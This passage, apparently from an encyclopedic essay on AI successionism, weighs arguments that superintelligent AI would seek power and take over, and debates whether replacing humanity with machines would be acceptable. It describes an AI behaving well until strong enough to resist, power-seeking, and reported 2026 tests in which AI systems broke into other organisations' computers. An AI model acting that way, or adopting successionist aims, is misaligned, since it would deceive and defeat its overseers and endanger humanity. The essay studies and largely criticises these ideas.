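2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after being switched off.
3. A system that understands this will behave well until it is strong enough to resist.
4. A superintelligence would then defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best players.

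This argument is conditional. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares limited his prediction to machines built with anything like modern methods and today's understanding. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it impossible to give a superintelligence the right goals. But people may get only one attempt, because a system that escaped control would not let them try again.

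Carlsmith divides a similar argument into six premises: by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand power; they will have strong incentives to do so; safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; some of the unsafe ones will seek power; this power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered; and that will be a catastrophe. He put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later. Small changes of opinion about each premise can more than double the total. If each has a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the overall chance is about 5 per cent; at 70 per cent each, it is about 12 per cent.

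The comparison with chess leaves out material advantage. A chess program that starts without its queen can lose to a strong player, and humans would begin a conflict with all the factories, power stations and armies. A rebellious machine would need time to obtain them, and other AI systems might help to stop it. A failed attempt by a weaker system might also warn people first. The argument is strongest if people have already let machines run many of their factories and weapons, or if machines improve too quickly for anyone to learn from early failures.

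### Humans as the successors

Some transhumanists expect humans to become the superior machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that microscopic robots would link people's brains to computers, and that the artificial part of their thinking would eventually far exceed the biological part. Moravec proposed replacing the brain altogether. In *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to compare the two. If they feel the same, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the program is running the patient's mind.

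In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson considers what might happen if people could be uploaded to computers. This would require fast, cheap computers, very detailed brain scans and good models of how each type of brain cell handles signals. Employers could then copy any willing uploaded worker. Hanson concludes that copying would push uploaded workers' wages down to little more than the cost of running them, and that ordinary humans would have to live on investments or charity. Employers would mostly copy the few hundred most productive people, so uploading would not let most of humanity keep its place.

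The science needed to upload a human brain is far from ready. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each cell behaves. If companies build superintelligence by training neural networks first, uploaded humans may arrive too late to compete with it. Brain implants could come sooner, but Hutter's point that the biological part would become superfluous applies to them.

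It is also unclear whether this would count as succession. If Moravec's surgeon left the original brain intact, the patient and the program would both claim to be the same person. People who accept the program's claim can say that humans are still in charge, but others will see only machines with human memories.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Being able to work out how to achieve a goal is different from having any particular goal. People often want to dominate because their ancestors competed for mates and food, but machines don't share that history. LeCun makes the same point with orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another.

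The objection shows that a sufficiently clever machine need not want power, but many of the people who warn about takeover already agree. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from Yudkowsky's institute, states that there is no reason to expect a machine to have a human lust for power, but argues that more resources would help with nearly every goal. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a capable system would acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

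How far this reply works depends on the task. A program booking a flight gains nothing from owning a power station, but one maximising a company's profits for decades might. Developers could avoid much of the danger by giving machines only small, short tasks, but Hendrycks expects competition to push developers towards assigning open-ended ones, such as finding new ways to make money. His argument also weakens Pinker's point about history, because competition among machines could favour power-seeking much as competition among animals did.

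### Would AI remain a tool?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people remained in charge. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species. On their view, power matters more than intelligence, and a machine has only the power people give it. Companies and governments take decades to reorganise around a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. During that time, people can audit the machines, restrict their access and install ways to shut them down. Many human jobs would then consist of supervising AI.

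*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity, which cannot make plans. Competition could also make those effects arrive sooner. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish notes that in the scenario *AI 2027* the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI projects avoid some of the usual obstacles.

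*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives would still be legally in charge and could overrule the machine. But if overruling it nearly always lost money, few would do so, and the machine would in effect make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same future and call it disempowerment. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether people could still change the machine's goals and survive switching it off.

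### Could people stop it?

Technology doesn't develop by itself. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Expectations can influence that decision. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, governments that think a rival is certain to build superintelligence have a reason to race, which makes superintelligence more likely. But fear of succession could also produce a political movement strong enough to prevent it.

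Countries find it easier to give up a technology when doing so doesn't help their enemies. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, but the major powers have kept their nuclear weapons. Advanced AI has civilian and military uses, so a ban would probably need agreement between rivals and a way to check that they kept to it.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI paused some of its training and reportedly shelved the release of a new model, which shows that a leading developer can stop when it sees a danger. But these pauses were voluntary, came after systems had caused harm, and did not bind rivals.

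A ban would also have to last. If it had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years. A pause that lasted only until people learned how to control superintelligent machines might be much shorter, if the problem can be solved. But keeping humans in charge after that would still require institutions that could control machines far more capable than their supervisors.

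## Would replacement by machines be acceptable?

Claim 6, that succession would be good or at least acceptable, does not follow from any forecast. Everyone now alive will die, but that does not make murder harmless. Getting from "machines will take over" to "we should let them" requires a further premise about what is valuable.

People who expect succession may not want it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a developer at a big AI laboratory who thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence and expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying.

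Claims about what is possible can cause a similar confusion. David Shapiro used to believe that humans are a stepping stone to machine life. He now rejects the idea, but in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), he still finds the arguments for it compelling, partly because nothing in science guarantees that humans will always be superior to machines. The lack of a guarantee supports claims 2 and 3, but it doesn't settle whether we should step aside.

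### Reasons for welcoming machine successors

Sutton, like Moravec, compares machines to children. David A. Price interviewed him for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the essay. Sutton asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked how he would feel if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He thought human extinction would be OK if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

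But parents don't usually accept being killed by their children, and societies lock up adults who kill. Parents can also expect a child to feel much as they do because it has the same kind of brain, whereas developers can't assume this about a machine. The comparison with children is a better argument for treating conscious machines kindly than for letting them replace us. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* uses it to argue more modestly that making such beings could add meaning to our lives, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. People could have artificial offspring for that reason and still have human ones.

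Two second-hand accounts suggest that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, thinks preferring humans is a prejudice. According to a news report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday celebration in 2015, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Price dates a similar conversation to 2017, the year his source, Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, came out. There, Page argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win.

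Speciesism usually means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. People could be guilty of it if they mistreated existing conscious machines. The charge is much weaker against people who decline to build their own successors, because a being that nobody creates has no interests to ignore. "Let the best minds win" also assumes that the winners would be morally best, but if Hendrycks is right about competition, they might be the most ruthless.

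Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that greater minds would have greater value. His "worthy successor" is an entity with more capability and more moral value than all of humanity. Sigal Samuel describes his argument in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He says consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compares it to a flame that humanity carries. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further and have far better experiences than ours, we should let it.

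The physicist Guillaume Verdon values the growth of intelligence for its own sake. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He describes it as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But a natural tendency doesn't create a duty to further it, just as the tendency of stars to burn out doesn't oblige anyone to help them do so. Verdon needs a separate reason to think that more intelligence is good even if nobody enjoys or benefits from it.

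### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller supplies a reason based on well-being. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so the artificial beings could have much better lives than ours.
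3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would produce more well-being if they supported artificial beings instead of humans.
4. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, at little cost to the people then alive.
5. If people can make later generations much better off without giving up much themselves, they should do so, even if different individuals are born as a result.
6. Therefore, we should replace our species with artificial beings.

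Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and mainly defends the fifth, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a country can use up its resources or conserve them. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries the two policies would have produced entirely different people. If the country uses everything up, its later inhabitants have hard lives, but they can't complain that conserving would have been better for them, since they would otherwise never have existed. Most people still think it wrong to use everything up. If they are right, the quality of future lives matters regardless of who lives them.

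That example is about making the future worse, but Shiller argues that a duty not to make it worse is hard to separate from a duty to make it better. When different choices produce different people, neither choice raises or lowers any particular person's well-being. We can only choose between a future with more well-being and one with less.

He rules out force and suicide, and does not claim that anyone should be barred from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing". He answers the objection that a life without difficulties would be shallow by saying that designers could give artificial beings limits and obstacles too. In a footnote, he calls it about equally plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of the premises is wrong.

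Premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Once machines could live elsewhere in the solar system, they would lose almost no sunlight by leaving Earth to humans, so human extinction would no longer greatly improve the future. Someone who wants to maximize well-being could still object to the tiny loss, but Shiller's principle applies only when the improvement is great.

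Premise 4 is also open to dispute. A person who wanted grandchildren, or who has spent her life on a language or religion she hopes will survive, might consider even a comfortable extinction a great loss. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. That would console some people, but others want human descendants.

### What the successors might lack

If nobody could be sure that the machines were conscious, premise 1 would make replacement a gamble. Suppose a machine's life would be worth 1.5 times as much as a human one if the machine were conscious, and nothing if it weren't. Replacing humans would then increase the expected value of the future only if the chance of consciousness was above two-thirds. A mistaken replacement might be permanent, whereas waiting a century to find out would use up only 0.01 per cent of the future of a civilisation that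 could last a million years.

Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. Anything intelligent enough to outcompete us might have to be conscious, or consciousness might occur in only a few kinds of information processing. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and he notes that current AI systems have nothing like them. This is weak evidence that they aren't conscious, since nobody knows whether the waves cause consciousness or merely accompany it in brains.

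He would also want the successors to be distinct individuals who cared about art and philosophy. Millions of copies of one model might behave more like a hive than a nation. Almost any machine would find physics useful, but human music may be a by-product of how our brains happen to work, and strict training for a single goal might eliminate anything like it. In his worst case, an unconscious machine turns the galaxy into paper clips and erases every record of us.

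A successionist can answer that these objections apply to bad successors, and that only good ones would be worthy. Alexander partly agrees. He says he could accept some machines as successors but doubts that they will appear by default. Producing them would take the same kind of work as making AI trustworthy enough to help decide humanity's fate. Even a successionist therefore has reason to oppose a race to build superintelligence, because it might produce the wrong successor.

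A milder form of succession would keep humans alive but let machines make the important decisions. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that AI systems could make much better decisions than people on many important subjects. It favours handing decisions to systems that would revise their values after careful reflection, because locking in something like today's values would probably lose almost all the value the future could have. For example, if people in 1700 had fixed their values permanently, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

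Good reflection is hard to recognise. Jan Kulveit, the first-named author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. In the persuasion contests with elite debaters, inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A machine that convinced us of a strange new moral claim might have discovered a truth, or it might only be very persuasive.

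### May people prefer their own kind?

Even if the machines were conscious individuals who loved art, Alexander would not accept every kind of replacement. He bets that if a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens came to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, even Page would side with humanity. He also argues that we wouldn't call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, because their rights to life, liberty and property did not depend on being more advanced than the colonists.

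The example works only against replacement by force, which Shiller rejects too. Partiality also gives people a reason to oppose replacement without force. A mother who spends her money on her own daughter doesn't have to prove that the girl is more valuable than other children. People might similarly want humans to have a future simply because they are human, without claiming that humans are the best possible beings.

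Successionists can reply that racists have defended partiality toward their own race in the same way. Partiality has limits, though. A mother may pay for her daughter's education, but not by stealing from another child. Humans who decline to create successors take nothing from anyone. But if billions of conscious machines already existed, partiality would not justify treating them as property.

They can also question who counts as our own kind. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Humans 10,000 years from now might also be as unlike us as the machines. At most, this is a reason to be indifferent between a human future and a machine one. Most people also care about nearer descendants, who would be much more like them than any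 machine.

Samuel rejects the ranking of lives that Faggella's argument depends on. She writes that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". If so, there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be worth less than machines. A successionist could answer that machine lives would be just as valuable to the machines, which is true but gives humans no reason to accept being replaced.

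In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether beings with greater capacities for pleasure, reason or flourishing would matter more than we do. He thinks people who base moral standing on these capacities should probably do so in an egalitarian way, which makes it harder to infer that having more of a capacity gives someone higher standing. Most people think, for instance, that a professor and someone with a severe intellectual disability have an equal right to life.

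Equality of this kind protects people who already exist. It is a weaker objection to Shiller, whose argument requires only that machines would have better lives, not higher standing. Samuel challenges him more directly by denying that people have to judge the future from a neutral point of view.

She admits that humanism has a problem of its own, because our species has always changed and "stay human" can't mean staying exactly as we are. She thinks humanists need to say which changes they would accept, and whether those include merging with machines.

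### Consent

Most people alive today have not agreed to be replaced by machines. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could bring about replacement only by force or trickery. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people "get to decide what happens to me".

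Nobody could undo human extinction, and humans who lost control to machines might never get it back. This makes replacement different from the Industrial Revolution, which someone might cite as an earlier change that nobody voted for. Every generation changes the world without asking the next, but people born after the Industrial Revolution could still pass factory laws and close coal mines.

Shiller's voluntary version avoids the objection but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. If every couple had one child, 8 billion people would dwindle to one after about 33 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. But if 1 per cent of people and their descendants had three children per couple instead, those 80 million people would have 8 billion descendants in the twelfth generation. Extinction would require nearly everyone to follow the plan for centuries, or someone to stop the rest from having children.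 If Shiller's limits on force hold, people might choose to have artificial children, but humanity would most likely continue.

### The New York symposium and the AI laboratories

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel was allowed to attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. She reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did staff from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and the audience applauded loudly.

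One guest, former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, some guests wanted to enhance humans or merge them with AI, while others wanted descendants that were no longer human. A biologist expected only a select group of people to make it through the merger.

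The symposium shows that some people at leading laboratories take successionism seriously, but not how many. If the laboratories together employed 10,000 people and 1 per cent were successionists, those 100 people could fill a small conference. Taking part also does not imply agreement. Carlsmith, interviewed on Faggella's series The Trajectory, described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that used AI as a set of tools, not as a replacement for humanity.

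Observers differ about how far the view has spread. Samuel says it is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, while Price calls it a niche position. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers often discuss such ideas but few believe them. He worries because the believers hold influential positions. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun says that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect everyone, and that prominent people in AI don't even agree that humans should stay in control.

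Some of the public evidence is ambiguous. Samuel mentions that the investor Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile, but some people may use the label only to show enthusiasm for technology. In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, which is a natural reading, but Musk didn't say in the post that humans should disappear. Landymore's report on Price's essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, has a headline that goes well beyond what Sutton said. Sutton stated his view openly and did not express a hope for extinction.

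An anonymous survey of a random sample of laboratory staff would be much better evidence. It would have to ask separately whether they expected machines to take control, whether they would welcome that, and whether they would accept human extinction. A single question about "successors" would group together people with very different views.

### Criticism of the movement

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit tries to explain why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. He argues that many AI developers know the argument that their work could be disastrous, but also want to think of themselves as good people. They may dread becoming obsolete, and have learned to associate technology with progress. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves this discomfort, because it makes the developers heroes and the outcome good. The story can also build on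 older ideas, such as that humans are wicked or that history moves in an inevitable direction.

If this explanation is right, successionism should be most common among people close to AI development. Lanier's experience fits, but he is only one observer, and he spends his time among such people. The explanation fits some believers badly, such as Shiller, a philosopher who reached his conclusion by extending familiar arguments about future generations.

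One reader objected that a similar story could discredit almost any belief, including Kulveit's own worries about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has suggested that people enjoy fearing AI because they feel they possess a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and because hardly any philosophers endorse it. His account may help someone notice a motive for believing too easily, but it can't show which of Shiller's premises is false.

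The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticise the movement's ancestry. They group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was also a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares the eugenicists with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and explained that he wanted technology to transform people completely.

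The comparison with eugenics bears on Shiller's argument, though a bad history doesn't make an idea wrong. Shiller says his argument parallels a principle that parents should select the child expected to have the best life. He ranks possible lives and recommends creating the better ones, as the eugenicists did, but unlike many of them he rejects coercion and doesn't rank human groups against each other. Defenders of transhumanism also deny that it is hostile to humanity. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of these movements, Ćirković (2026) calls the supposed symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false.

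Torres has since argued that the word "successionism" is too narrow. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) uses "pro-extinctionism" for any view that posthumans should replace our species, whether those posthumans are independent machines or transformed humans. Some transhumanists say ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, arguing that posthumans would regard ordinary humans as useless and a waste of resources.

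That forecast is a useful warning to anyone who assumes that coexistence would be easy. But a person who hopes for coexistence doesn't favour extinction just because the hope may fail. Torres's examples include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though with risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Calling him a pro-extinctionist on this evidence treats a predicted result of his hopes as something he wants.
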